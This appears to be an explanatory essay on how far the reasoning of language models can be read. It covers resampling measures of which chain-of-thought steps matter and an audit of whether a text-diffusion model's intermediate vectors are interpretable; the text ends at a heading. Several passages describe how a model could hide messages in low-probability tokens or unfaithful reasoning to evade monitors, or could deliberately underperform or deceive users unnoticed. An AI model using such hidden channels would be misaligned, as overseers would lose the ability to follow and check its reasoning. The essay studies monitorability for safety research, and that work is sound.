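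Here s is the prompt and all the text so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach a particular answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after a is added. The advantage is positive if the step made that answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely. The answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer because they want to know what led the model to it, whether or not it was correct.

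They estimate both probabilities by sampling 50 continuations from each point between steps and counting how many reach the answer. In the geometry problem described earlier, the self-check that made no difference (step 220) has an advantage of zero. At the self-check that uncovered the sign error (step 305), the count rises from about 26 continuations out of 50 to about 47:

A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

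All 50 continuations from step 305 started from identical text, so the model's activations for that text were identical too. Only the sampler's random draws differed, and about half of the continuations ended with some other answer. Finding the error at that point was therefore partly luck. A single transcript can't show this, and a reader would probably assume that the reasoning before step 305 led the model to find the error.

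The advantages of all the steps in a response add up to the total change in the model's probability of reaching its answer, because Q for one step is V for the next. If that probability starts at 95%, the steps can raise it by at most 5 points in total, however long the response is. A long, careful argument can therefore consist almost entirely of steps with no advantage.

### How much 50 continuations can show

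An estimate from fifty continuations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true probability is near 50%. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two such estimates reliably detects only differences of about 28 points or more, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 392 continuations at each step.

They get around this by combining neighbouring steps. An algorithm divides the response into stretches over which the probability seems constant. A 25-step stretch provides 1,250 continuations, enough for a much more precise estimate. A step counts as consequential if it falls on the boundary between two stretches and there is at least a 95% chance that the probability changed there by more than 10 points. When the researchers split the continuations randomly in half, 97% to 99% of the consequential steps found in one half were also found in the other.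 When they compared each step only with the next, just 10% to 36% of the findings were replicated.

The main risk is that when the probability climbs gradually over several steps, the algorithm will often attribute the whole change to one of them. Du and colleagues estimate that gradual climbs affect at most 13% of responses in any of their tests.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. With thinking mode off, the steps most often consequential were those that expressed doubt or checked earlier work in correct responses, and those that stated the final answer in incorrect ones. The model seems to have often produced a wrong answer at the end, with little in the preceding text leading to it.

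Resampling can also add to the hint experiments, which only show whether the chain of thought mentions a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which readers had overwhelmingly judged the author in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The responses were nearly as long as before, but in most of them no single step, even one that mentioned the expert, had much effect on the verdict.

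### What thinking mode changes

Du and colleagues also examined how the chance of a correct answer changes over a whole response. They call a response "high throughout" if at least 32 of the 50 continuations from every step reach the correct answer. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were high throughout from 24% to 61%. With thinking off, the share rose from 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 8-billion one. Most of the improvement came from responses that were likely to reach the correct answer from the first step, and much less came from responses that recovered partway through.

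To save computation, the researchers kept only the shortest 81% of the thinking-mode responses. The dropped responses probably covered many of the problems that were hardest for the model. But even if none of the dropped responses had been high throughout, the share would still have been about 49%, twice the figure without thinking.

According to Du and colleagues, thinking and scale help "by ensuring more problems are effectively solved before the response begins". That goes further than their evidence, because they measured these probabilities by letting the model reason to the end. Someone who is good at long multiplication will nearly always get 12,345 × 6,789 right on paper without knowing the product beforehand. The result shows that thinking mode makes success more predictable. Testing whether the model already had the solution would require forcing it to answer before it finished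 reasoning.

Few incorrect responses were on course for their wrong answer from the start: 1% to 3% with thinking off and 12% with thinking on. With thinking on, the model reached 59% of its wrong answers gradually and 24% through one sudden step.

### Finding the important steps by reading

If the text showed which steps mattered, a reader could find them without generating thousands of continuations. Du and colleagues gave language-model judges the question, the correct answer and the full response, and asked them to rate how much each step changed the probability of the model's final answer. They also trained critics, language models with an extra output layer that learns to predict these probabilities from examples.

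Their score averages precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. Flagging steps at random scores about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. A perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of samples. The researchers estimate a realistic maximum of about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half.

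The best judge without special training scored 0.065. Critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, using new problems from the same sets. On correct responses they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, and larger critics were hardly better than small ones.

When the critics flagged only the 0.5% of steps they rated highest, between 55% and 60% of the flagged steps in incorrect responses were consequential, compared with between 8% and 16% in correct responses. This makes the critics less useful for understanding how a model solves a problem, because the consequential steps in correct responses are where it found the solution.

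In many incorrect responses, the consequential step is the one that states the final answer. A critic can learn to flag that step without understanding the reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than good ideas.

These scores don't prove that the text lacks the information, because a stronger reader might find more of it. But any reader can infer only so much from the text alone, because a sentence's advantage also depends on what else the model might have written. A sentence that points out an error may lead a weak model to the right answer but make no difference to a strong model that would have found the error anyway.

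The evidence is also narrow. The responses came from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all were to mathematics problems. Only the smallest model was tested with thinking mode on. It's unclear how well these findings apply to the leading models.

Resampling takes enough compute to explain the choice of small models. If the continuations average about half the length of the original response, sampling N of them from each of T steps produces about N × T/2 times as much text as the original. For 50 continuations and 300 steps, that is 7,500 times as much. Doubling the length of the response roughly quadruples the compute. The method also needs access to the full chain of thought and a way to restart the model from the middle of it, which outsiders don't have when a developer publishes only a summary.

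### Two other measures of a step

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to ask a slightly different question, namely what would have happened if the model had written something else at that point. They compare the answers that follow the original sentence with the answers that follow a replacement:

importance = D[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The researchers count only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, which they judge by turning both sentences into vectors and measuring the angle between them.

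They measured this counterfactual importance in 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter model, two for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt scored higher than those that did calculations. But when they forced the model to answer partway through, calculations changed the answer most. The two results are compatible because a plan can make a calculation almost certain to follow, while the answer becomes available only after the model has done the calculation.

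Advantage and counterfactual importance differ most on steps that the model was nearly certain to write. Suppose it writes a particular step 90% of the time and then reaches its original answer in 90% of cases, but reaches that answer in only 40% of cases if it writes something else. The probability before the step already allows for this:

V = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

The advantage is therefore only 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, although replacing the step would lower the probability by 0.50. Du and colleagues prove the general relationship, in which π is the probability of writing the step:

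Q(s, a) − (average Q of the alternatives) = A(s, a) / (1 − π)

Both numbers are right because the step is essential to the answer but also predictable. The first number is useful for finding where the response changed course, and the second for finding whether the answer depends on the step.

The second number is harder to estimate. With π at 0.9, only about 10 of every 100 continuations contain a different step, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than that. The result also depends on which sentences count as different. "x = 3" and "x = 4" might get a high similarity score, although the change could decide the answer.

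Their measure also doesn't show which answers a sentence makes more or less likely. Suppose 50% of continuations answer 19 whether or not the model writes a certain sentence, but the sentence lowers the share answering 20 from 45% to 5% and raises the share answering 18 from 5% to 45%. The divergence is about 0.88, but the advantage for the answer 19 is zero.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure how much each step helps someone predict the correct answer. If Y is the correct answer and X(j) is the text up to step j, the information gain of that step is:

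gain = log p(Y | X(j)) − log p(Y | X(j−1))

To estimate these probabilities, they train a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from an unfinished chain of thought. In one of their examples, the task is to find z = 2(u + v), where u is 12 and v is 13. If the supervisor's probability for the correct answer, 50, rises from 0.2 before the step u + v = 25 to 0.6 after it, the step's gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1.

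Ton and colleagues want to find a model's wrong steps without paying people to label them. They assume that a correct step adds information about the right answer, and that once the model reaches an operation it never learned, nothing it writes afterwards adds any. The second assumption is strong for reasoning models, which sometimes go wrong and then correct themselves. Ton and colleagues reply that only the steps on the wrong path should show no gain in information.

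Measuring information gain takes less compute than resampling once the supervisor exists, but the result depends on what the supervisor can compute. If the supervisor can already add 12 and 13, the step that writes 25 may show no gain, even if the original model couldn't have continued without it.

The table applies the three definitions to some invented cases. Advantage here is towards the model's own final answer.

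| Step | Advantage | Counterfactual importance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essential step that the model almost always writes | Near zero | High | Positive if the supervisor couldn't predict the result |
| An unexpected plan that leads to the right method | High | High | Near zero |
| An unexpected mistake that leads to a wrong answer | High | High | Zero or negative |
| A correct result that the model then ignores | Near zero | Near zero | Positive |

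Sentence 13 of the binary problem belongs in the second row. Its plan to convert the number to decimal would barely help a supervisor guess the answer, 19, yet it changed which answer the model was heading toward. A single ranking of "important steps" would not distinguish how much a step tells a supervisor from how much it influences the model's answer.

All three measures can also miss a step that matters when the model has another way to reach the same result. If the model catches the geometry error in step 305 but would otherwise have caught it in step 320, step 305 makes little difference to the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle such cases.

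These methods also don't show the computation inside a step. In the binary problem, the model writes that floor(log₂(419,430)) + 1 = 19. It may have estimated the logarithm, noticed that 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, or remembered that numbers of about this size have 19 binary digits. Resampling could show how reliably the model gets from this line to its final answer, but all three procedures would give 19, so telling them apart takes evidence from the model's activations.

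## What the intermediate states of a text-diffusion model contain

A denoising step in DiffusionGemma passes the 256 tokens on the canvas and a self-conditioning vector for each position to the next step. Anyone can read the tokens, but the vectors are lists of numbers. If people can't interpret the vectors, the model can do a lot of sequential work that they can't follow before it returns a finished canvas.

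Each vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes it as a memory of the model's earlier predictions and its confidence in them, but that doesn't establish what information later steps use. A model could in principle hide a message in the tiny probabilities it gives to irrelevant tokens, for example by giving "plum" 0.1% to mean one thing and 0.2% to mean another. The vector would still be an average of ordinary embeddings, and a list of the most likely tokens wouldn't reveal the message.

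### What the vectors do to the depth figures

Opaque serial depth is the longest computation a model can do between states that people can interpret. Engels and colleagues used an automated tool to calculate upper limits on this depth for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, at a text length of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Longest hidden stretch | Depth (upper limit) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
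| Gemma 4 26B A4B | One forward pass | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | One denoising step | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 48 denoising steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The ratios are 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 and 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6. If the vectors are readable, someone can inspect the model's state after every step, so no hidden stretch is longer than one step. Otherwise, the hidden stretch runs from the first step to the finished canvas.

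The 48 steps are only 28.6 times as deep as one pass. The two figures for DiffusionGemma imply that each step after the first adds (608,016 − 23,571) / 47, or about 12,400, which is roughly half the depth of the first. The difference probably comes from sorting tokens. Both models send each token to a few of their 128 "expert" subnetworks, and the software sorts the tokens by expert to save time. Sorting 256,000 tokens of context adds more depth than sorting a canvas of 256. Engels and colleagues point out that this sorting isn't really part of the computation's depth, but their tool can't exclude it. Their formulas do exclude it, and in them depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of denoising steps, so 28.6 may understate the worst case.

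However, 48 steps is the maximum, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16. At 12,400 per extra step, the depth is then about 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's. That ratio is still much larger than 1.1, and the difference depends entirely on whether the vectors count as readable.

### Cutting each vector down to a few tokens

To find out, Engels and colleagues removed nearly everything from the vectors and checked whether the model still worked. They intervened just before the program turns the probabilities into a vector:

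S′ = softmax(f(ℓ/τ)) · W_E

The function f leaves the logits of a few likely tokens alone and gives all the others the same low value. In one version it keeps the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in the other it keeps every token with a probability of at least 3%. The researchers chose the low value so that the kept tokens retain their exact probabilities:

c = ln( R / (V − n) )

R is the sum of exp(ℓ/τ) over the discarded tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and n is the number of tokens kept.

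Suppose a position has 60% on "eight", 30% on "nine", 2% on "seven", and the last 8% scattered over the rest of the vocabulary. The 3% threshold keeps "eight" and "nine" and spreads the other 10% evenly over about 262,000 tokens, or roughly 0.00004% each. The new vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "eight", plus 0.3 times the embedding of "nine", plus 0.1 times the average embedding of everything else. This removes the 2% for "seven" and any message in the scattered 8%.

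The researchers made this cut at every position and every step, then ran benchmarks in coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science with thinking mode on. When the cut kept the top eight tokens or used the 3% threshold, the model did as well as the unmodified version. Stricter cuts tended to lower its scores. An even spread over the whole vocabulary is an unfamiliar input for the model, so the test may exaggerate how much the model needs what the cut removes. This makes the lack of measurable harm from the milder cuts more impressive.

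The test does not fully rule out hidden information. The kept tokens retain their exact probabilities, so a difference between 60% and 61% remains after the cut and could in principle carry a message. The scores are also averages, which could hide failures on particular problems. Engels and colleagues list whether the cut causes such failures as an open question.

The unmodified model might sometimes use patterns among unlikely tokens, even if it can do just as well without them. A developer who wanted to rule this out could run the restricted version all the time, since its vectors can't pass such patterns on. Judging by the benchmarks, this would reduce accuracy only slightly.

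### What the kept tokens are

Even a short list of tokens could be a private code. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the kept tokens with the text that the model eventually produced. They used 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, or four canvases. They turned off early stopping, so every canvas went through all 48 steps. Each kept token went into the first of these categories that fitted:

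1. It is the final token at that position.
2. It is the final token at another position, up to ten places away.
3. It is similar in meaning to the final token at that position, which they defined as being among the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings.
4. It is similar in meaning to a final token nearby.
5. It is something else, which they counted as uninterpretable.

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the kept tokens fell into the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. (The caption of the results chart gives the threshold as 0.3, but the text and the benchmark tests use 0.03.) The vectors therefore mostly pass on guesses about the words that will end up at or near that position.

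The top-eight version had far more tokens in the last category, especially at later steps, when the model is usually almost certain. If a position has 99.8% on "eight", the other seven tokens on the list share the remaining 0.2% and are close to arbitrary, so perhaps only one of the eight would match the final text. The 3% threshold would keep only "eight", so everything it kept would match.

Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that the seven leftover tokens convey opaque reasoning. The two cuts together address much of this concern, because the 3% threshold removes those tokens from confident positions without lowering the benchmark scores.

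The categories are fairly broad. A token can match the final token or any of 50 similar ones at each of 21 positions, so up to 1,071 different tokens count as matches. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a token drawn at random would rarely match, but commas and words like "the" occur almost everywhere and would match by chance. Comparing the kept tokens with the finished text of an unrelated response would show how much of the 85% comes from common words.

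In another respect the categories are too strict. A readable word from a phrasing that the model later dropped would count as uninterpretable. So would an intermediate result that the model used for a few steps and then overwrote. Someone monitoring the model may care more about these tokens than about early guesses at the final text.

### Keeping only the most likely token

In August 2026, a follow-up study by other researchers reduced the vectors further, keeping only the most likely token at each position. With the usual sampler settings, the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The researchers then tried gentler sampler settings.

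| Setting | Usual | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, first to last step | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy limit for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The gentler settings prevented most of the loops, and the model performed well with one token per vector. The researchers conclude that the sampler caused most of the earlier loss of performance.

According to the follow-up paper, performance fell significantly when Engels and colleagues cut the vectors to the top few tokens. In their audit, this was true only when they kept fewer than eight tokens. Keeping the top eight matched the unmodified model, so the follow-up extended a successful result from eight tokens to one.

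The explanation is plausible, because Google DeepMind had seen similar loops in a model with intact vectors. Before its last stage of training, DiffusionGemma often broke down when limited to 48 steps. In one example, it correctly worked out the energy levels of a quantum system, checked its answer several times, and then wrote closing brackets until it ran out of space. The released version still repeats itself occasionally. Loops are evidently a common failure when the model has to finish a canvas in few steps, so they don't show that it lacked information it needed for reasoning.

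However, the gentler sampler also allowed twice as many steps and accepted fewer tokens at each one, so the model could build up the canvas gradually, with each accepted token available to later steps. The canvas may have taken over some of the runners-up's usual role. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without the runners-up when it runs more slowly, but leaves open whether they matter at normal speed.

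### When a runner-up changes the answer

The follow-up also looked for tasks in which the lower-ranked candidates matter. In one, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter between A and W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. The researchers then paused it partway through and raised the probability of H at the first position, while keeping G the most likely letter there. One step later, the model's most likely second letter had changed from J to K.

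K is the right answer for H, so the prediction at the second position was based on H, even though H ranked below G. An observer who saw only the leading tokens would have taken G followed by K for a mistake. Seeing the runners-up as well would let the observer work out where the K came from.

When the researchers boosted several letters at once, the matching answers all rose together more often than chance would predict. The model was apparently shifting several letters in parallel. The researchers suggest a simple mechanism, in which the model represents the letters as points around a circle and moves three places on by turning the circle through 3/26 of a full turn. A turn is a linear operation, so it acts on a blend in the same way as on each part of it:

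turn(0.6 G + 0.4 H) = 0.6 J + 0.4 K

They found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three. The same picture suggests why, though the following calculation is an original illustration and nobody has shown that DiffusionGemma stores letters this way. Number the letters from A = 0, and represent letter n by zⁿ, where z is the complex number for a turn of 1/26. Moving three places on means multiplying by z³, but tripling a letter's position means cubing the whole expression. For the same blend of G (6) and H (7), this gives:

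(0.6z⁶ + 0.4z⁷)³ = 0.216z¹⁸ + 0.432z¹⁹ + 0.288z²⁰ + 0.064z²¹

The correct answers are S (18) and V (21), but most of the weight is on T and U, which are wrong for both letters. A model would have to separate the candidates before it could produce both answers, so a blend is useful for only some kinds of parallel work.

In the letter experiment, the researchers added the extra probability themselves, so it doesn't show whether the model uses runner-up tokens without intervention. Their second case is better evidence. They asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in either direction. For the first few steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." Meanwhile, the words of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost no probability until they replaced the first sentence. Removing the second phrase's tokens from the vectors while they were still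 less probable could prevent the switch.

The second phrase is a palindrome, but the first isn't, because reversing it gives "all fall leaves when fall leaves all". The experiment shows only that the growing alternative was necessary for the switch, not that the model noticed its mistake. The researchers found this case by searching for one, and they describe such cases as rare.

### Comparing a mixture with a written token

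These cases suggest that a diffusion model's intermediate states may be more informative than a chain of thought. If an autoregressive model writes "eight", the text doesn't show whether "nine" was a close second. A developer can record the probabilities for every token, but the sampler passes on only the token it chose. Later passes can still read the stored activations at that position, which may contain traces of the alternatives. In DiffusionGemma, the runners-up are part of the input to the next step, so a list of them shows information the model can use. In the palindrome case, an observer with access to these lists could have predicted the second phrase several steps before it appeared on the canvas.

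But a mixture doesn't show which candidates belong together, because the vectors hold separate probabilities for each position. The two phrases differ at five of their seven words. If both are candidates, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose one word at each of those positions, and only two of them produce one of the original phrases. Here a reader can easily tell which words go together because both phrases make sense. With two similar lines of argument, a reader might combine parts of each into one that was never part of the model's reasoning.

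It can also be hard to tell what a probability means. A 30 per cent probability on "nine" at one position might reflect a rival answer, or it might reflect only uncertainty about where nearby the word will appear.

The amount of material is a practical obstacle to monitoring. At around 12 steps per canvas, a 4,000-token response comes with about 48,000 sets of candidates, most of them repetitive. Engels and colleagues expect that giving a monitor all of these would be considerably more expensive than giving it the finished text. They suggest filtering out candidates that resemble the final tokens, and think diffusion models might then be easier to monitor than autoregressive ones, though their audit didn't test this.

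### Monitoring the finished text

The audit did test the more ordinary case of a monitor that reads only the finished response, including the chain of thought. Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the public part of the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues, in which a separate model tries to infer, for example, whether a hint influenced the answer. The two Gemma models got similar scores.

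The comparison covers only half of the 12 public data sets. The researchers dropped five of the nine intervention tests because at least one of the models barely responded to the change in its input, which left nothing for a monitor to detect. They also dropped the only outcome-property test, which checks whether a model lies about having completed a task with a missing image, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. That left four intervention tests and two process tests in mathematics and physics. The intervention tests covered hints in science and mathematics questions, some of them in cipher, and a user's opinion on a moral question. None of the six tests measures whether a monitor could catch DiffusionGemma deliberately underperforming or deceiving a user, so "similarly monitorable" may not hold for those behaviors.

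Two other features of the comparison complicate the result. The first is that DiffusionGemma's responses ran over many canvases, which probably made it look easier to monitor. Each new canvas has to build on the finished text before it, just as Gemma 4 builds on its own tokens. If DiffusionGemma did all its reasoning within one canvas, it could revise or erase its working before anyone read it, and a monitor might do worse. Engels and colleagues propose tests that take fewer than 256 tokens to answer, so that each response fits in one canvas. These tests would become more important if developers enlarged the canvas, because a long argument might then fit inside it.

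The second works in the opposite direction, because DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test, and Guan and colleagues had found that longer ones are generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma was therefore as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 even though the monitor had less text to read. The researchers couldn't correct for this because developers can't set how long either model thinks. Training explains at least part of the difference, since Google DeepMind reports that the last stage made DiffusionGemma's responses nearly half as long.

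Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there's no reason to assume they cancel out. In any case, the scores are for finished text, so they aren't evidence that people can read the vectors. A model's final text could explain its reasoning well while its intermediate states remained unreadable, or the other way round.

### What the word "interpretable" takes for granted

Engels and colleagues warn that their argument for calling the states interpretable isn't conclusive. A chain of thought can be unfaithful or obfuscated even in plain English. They think the danger is greater with vectors translated into tokens, because the labels might lead people to accept deceptive reasoning as benign. The benchmark test shows that a few tokens carry enough information for the model to function, and the categories show that most of those tokens resemble the final text. Neither result establishes that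 the model uses the token "eight" to represent the number eight. The letter experiment is some evidence that it uses candidates with their ordinary meanings, since boosting H raised K, but it covers only one very simple task.

The depth ratio of 1.1 depends on this assumption too, and it concerns only variable transparency. The audit doesn't show that the model's *algorithmic* transparency is preserved, although Google DeepMind cites it for that claim in its technical report. Engels and colleagues think the procedure behind a canvas is harder to recover than the one behind autoregressive text, even when every intermediate state is readable.

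Much of the good news also depends on DiffusionGemma's vectors always being averages of token embeddings, which gives an obvious way to turn them back into tokens. Some experimental models instead reason in vectors that have no such link to the vocabulary. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes work on two of them, COCONUT and CODI, in which a method based on the logit lens recovered only part of the intermediate computation, and only for mathematics. Swapping activations between runs of CODI gave evidence that its vectors can store intermediate results, but that doesn't mean the vectors are easy to read.

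Engels and colleagues warn that extensive outcome-based reinforcement learning might make a future model's vectors much more opaque. DiffusionGemma's last training stage already included some reinforcement learning of this kind. It rewarded good responses in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and taught the model to finish in fewer steps. The audit examined the model after this stage, so at least some reinforcement learning is compatible with vectors that pass the truncation test.

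In this case, the training may even have made the vectors easier to read, because it lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. Google DeepMind reports that entropy kept falling, and the model kept getting faster, even after the rewards had levelled off. When the probability of a position's leading token rises from 60% to 99%, the position's vector moves close to that token's embedding and can carry less other information. The same stage roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per forward pass, from 5 to nearly 20, which cuts a full canvas from about 51 passes to 13. That shortens the longest hidden computation if the vectors are opaque, but it also leaves fewer snapshots to inspect and more work between snapshots.

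A model with low entropy can still use a private code. It can be 99% certain of a token and use that token in an unusual way, as Baherwani and colleagues' model did when it learned to write "wait" after the answer it would keep. To learn whether this kind of training makes the vectors easier or harder to read, researchers could repeat the truncation test and the letter experiment on the version of DiffusionGemma from before the last stage, and again after much more reinforcement learning.

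## Why the order of reasoning is hard to recover in text diffusion

A developer with a record of every token that DiffusionGemma considers likely, at every position and denoising step, might still be unable to tell which guesses led to which others. Engels and colleagues think this is a bigger problem for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones. Any prediction on the canvas can change at any step, and the change can depend on everything else there, so the model could spread a single calculation over many positions and steps.

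### Counting the possible influences

A rough count gives some idea of the difference. It is original arithmetic, not taken from the audit. Take 256 tokens and leave out the prompt. In left-to-right generation, each token can depend on all the tokens before it, so the first depends on none, the second on one, and the last on 255:

0 + 1 + 2 + … + 255 = (256 × 255) / 2 = 32,640

In DiffusionGemma, the content of each of the 256 positions after one step can affect the prediction at every position in the next step, including its own. That makes 256², or 65,536, possible influences between one step and the next. A run of 12 steps has 11 such transitions, and a run of 48 has 47.

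| How the model writes 256 tokens | Possible influences | Relative to left-to-right |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 32,640 | 1 |
| 12 denoising steps (about the average) | 720,896 | 22 |
| 48 denoising steps (the maximum) | 3,080,192 | 94 |

The design makes these influences possible, but most of them probably don't affect a given answer, and nobody has counted the ones that do.

The direction of the influences may matter more than how many there are. In a finished canvas, a 44 may depend on a 53 below it, and that 53 may depend on an earlier version of the 44.

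### Writing out of order

Engels and colleagues looked for signs that DiffusionGemma uses this freedom. In one of their simplest cases, they asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first denoising step, its predictions of the words were still uncertain, but it predicted with near certainty that every position beyond the 55th would hold padding, the tokens that fill the unused part of a canvas. The finished response was 50 tokens long.

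They turned this into an estimate of length. If p(i) is the model's probability that position i will be padding, then the expected length of the response is

E[L] = Σ (1 − p(i))

For example, if six positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.5 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate after one step was close to the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact. A reader could not tell from the finished response that its length was determined before its content.

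Computer code often develops out of order too. When the researchers asked for a Python function that returns the longest contiguous subarray of a list, the model first settled the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and only after that the variables the loop uses and the comments. Those variables appear above the loop in the finished function, so a reader would assume that the model set them up first and wrote the loop to fit. According to the audit, the same pattern recurs across many coding prompts.

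The model sometimes seems to select a word before selecting its position. When the researchers asked for a function to classify sequences of brackets, the word "bracket" became likely at a cluster of positions in the function's description before its final places were set. They call this token smearing. It is most common with commas, line breaks and words that the answer is bound to contain.

They saw no smearing when they asked for a Collatz sequence, in which each number is half the previous one if that was even, and three times it plus one if it was odd. This was because the model couldn't guess more than one number ahead. The result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the order is easiest to follow in problems where each step depends on the last, which are the ones where a model most needs intermediate results.

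### Nine squares or eight

In the audit's most detailed case, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to put its answer before its reasoning. The model changed its answer while it was generating the reasoning below it, as it had in the earlier calculation that came to −25.

At step 3, the model was split about evenly between a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so every word after the number would come one position later in "12 squares lie" than in "9 squares lie". The canvas held two overlapping copies of the same text, one shifted by a token, which Engels and colleagues call sequence smearing. By step 4, the leading answer was 9. (The audit's main text puts the collapse of the two-digit version at this step, but one of its captions puts it at step 6.) By step 7, the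 model had finished working out the square roots of 400 and 800 and had changed its answer to 8, with much higher confidence.

Engels and colleagues describe the 9 as incorrect and the change as a self-correction. However, the question is ambiguous, which they don't discuss. The analysis in the rest of this passage is original. The squares in this range run from 20² = 400 to 28² = 784, so there are nine if 400 counts as "between 400 and 800" and eight if it doesn't. At least three procedures would fit the snapshots:

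- The model made a rough guess of 9, then counted properly and got 8.
- It counted the squares from 400 to 784 correctly, then reread "between" and left out the 400.
- It replaced a guess with the difference between the two roots, rounded down: 28 − 20 = 8.

The last procedure happens to give the right answer here under the stricter reading, but it isn't a reliable way to count. Someone could learn more by changing the numbers in the question:

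| Procedure | Between 400 and 800 | Between 401 and 800 | Between 400 and 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the squares, including the endpoints | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Count the squares, leaving out the endpoints | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Subtract the rounded roots | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Changing the lower limit to 401 would remove the ambiguity. If the model's early answer were still 9, it was probably a guess in the original case too. With 784 as the upper limit, the final answer would distinguish a strict count from a subtraction. As with the edits to the Catalan list, every snapshot is readable, but we can tell the procedures apart only by changing the input.

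The audit suggests that researchers could automate descriptions of what the model does on a canvas. For this problem, the description would be that the model first works out the squares and then determines how many there are. That may be detailed enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model did any working, but it would not help an engineer who wants to know why the model sometimes miscounts by one.

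The snapshots also don't prove that the working caused the answer to change. The answer changed while the working was filling in, as we would expect if the model was using the working. But the network computes all its predictions in the same forward pass, so a hidden calculation could have updated both the working and the answer.

The model doesn't always correct itself. Engels and colleagues also saw it "lock in" an answer before the reasoning had settled, and the answer was then hard to change. This was common when a different answer would have needed a different number of tokens, because all the text after it would have had to move, which doesn't happen when 9 changes to 8. They suggest that correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about its answer until the reasoning is done.

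The researchers find sequence smearing somewhat worrying because it means the model can hold several multi-token alternatives at once, and a reader may struggle to put each one back together. In the squares case, though, the two versions differed mainly in spacing. The researchers looked for a canvas holding two sequences with quite different meanings and found no convincing example. The palindrome in the August 2026 follow-up, where one phrase gradually replaced another, comes closer to this.

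### A step missing from the finished text

The finished text in the squares case contains the working, but in another case it leaves out a number that the model seems to have relied on.

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and to replace any 3 in the units position with "Gold". For example, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34. The model needs the 13 to calculate the 21 and the 34, but it can't leave the 3 in its answer. According to the audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model, can't do this task without a chain of thought.

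DiffusionGemma could sometimes do it within the canvas. It often wrote the 3 first, then replaced it with "Gold" after the later numbers had stopped changing. At other times, "Gold" became the second or third most likely token but never the first, perhaps because the model had already fixed the 3 in place.

According to the audit, the 3 was causally necessary for getting the later numbers right. The order of events makes this plausible but is weaker evidence than an intervention. The model may have computed 21 from the 5 and the 8 without using the token between them, since 5 + 8 + 8 = 21. A direct test would be to stop the model from ever predicting a 3 at that position and check whether the later numbers were still right.

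A reader of this answer can easily recover the 3 because the prompt states the rule for replacing it. Other problems might not come with such a rule, and a model could then use an intermediate result, overwrite it with something unrelated, and return a canvas that gives no hint of it. Engels and colleagues conclude that monitoring could in principle require access to the intermediate states, even though DiffusionGemma's finished text was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's.

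In one respect, DiffusionGemma's reasoning is easier to recover than an autoregressive model's. If an autoregressive model managed to write "1Gold" and then 21, it too would have used a number that never appeared in its final text, but that number would have existed only in its activations. In DiffusionGemma, the 3 was an ordinary token for several steps, so anyone who kept the snapshots could read it.

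### The order in which tokens settle

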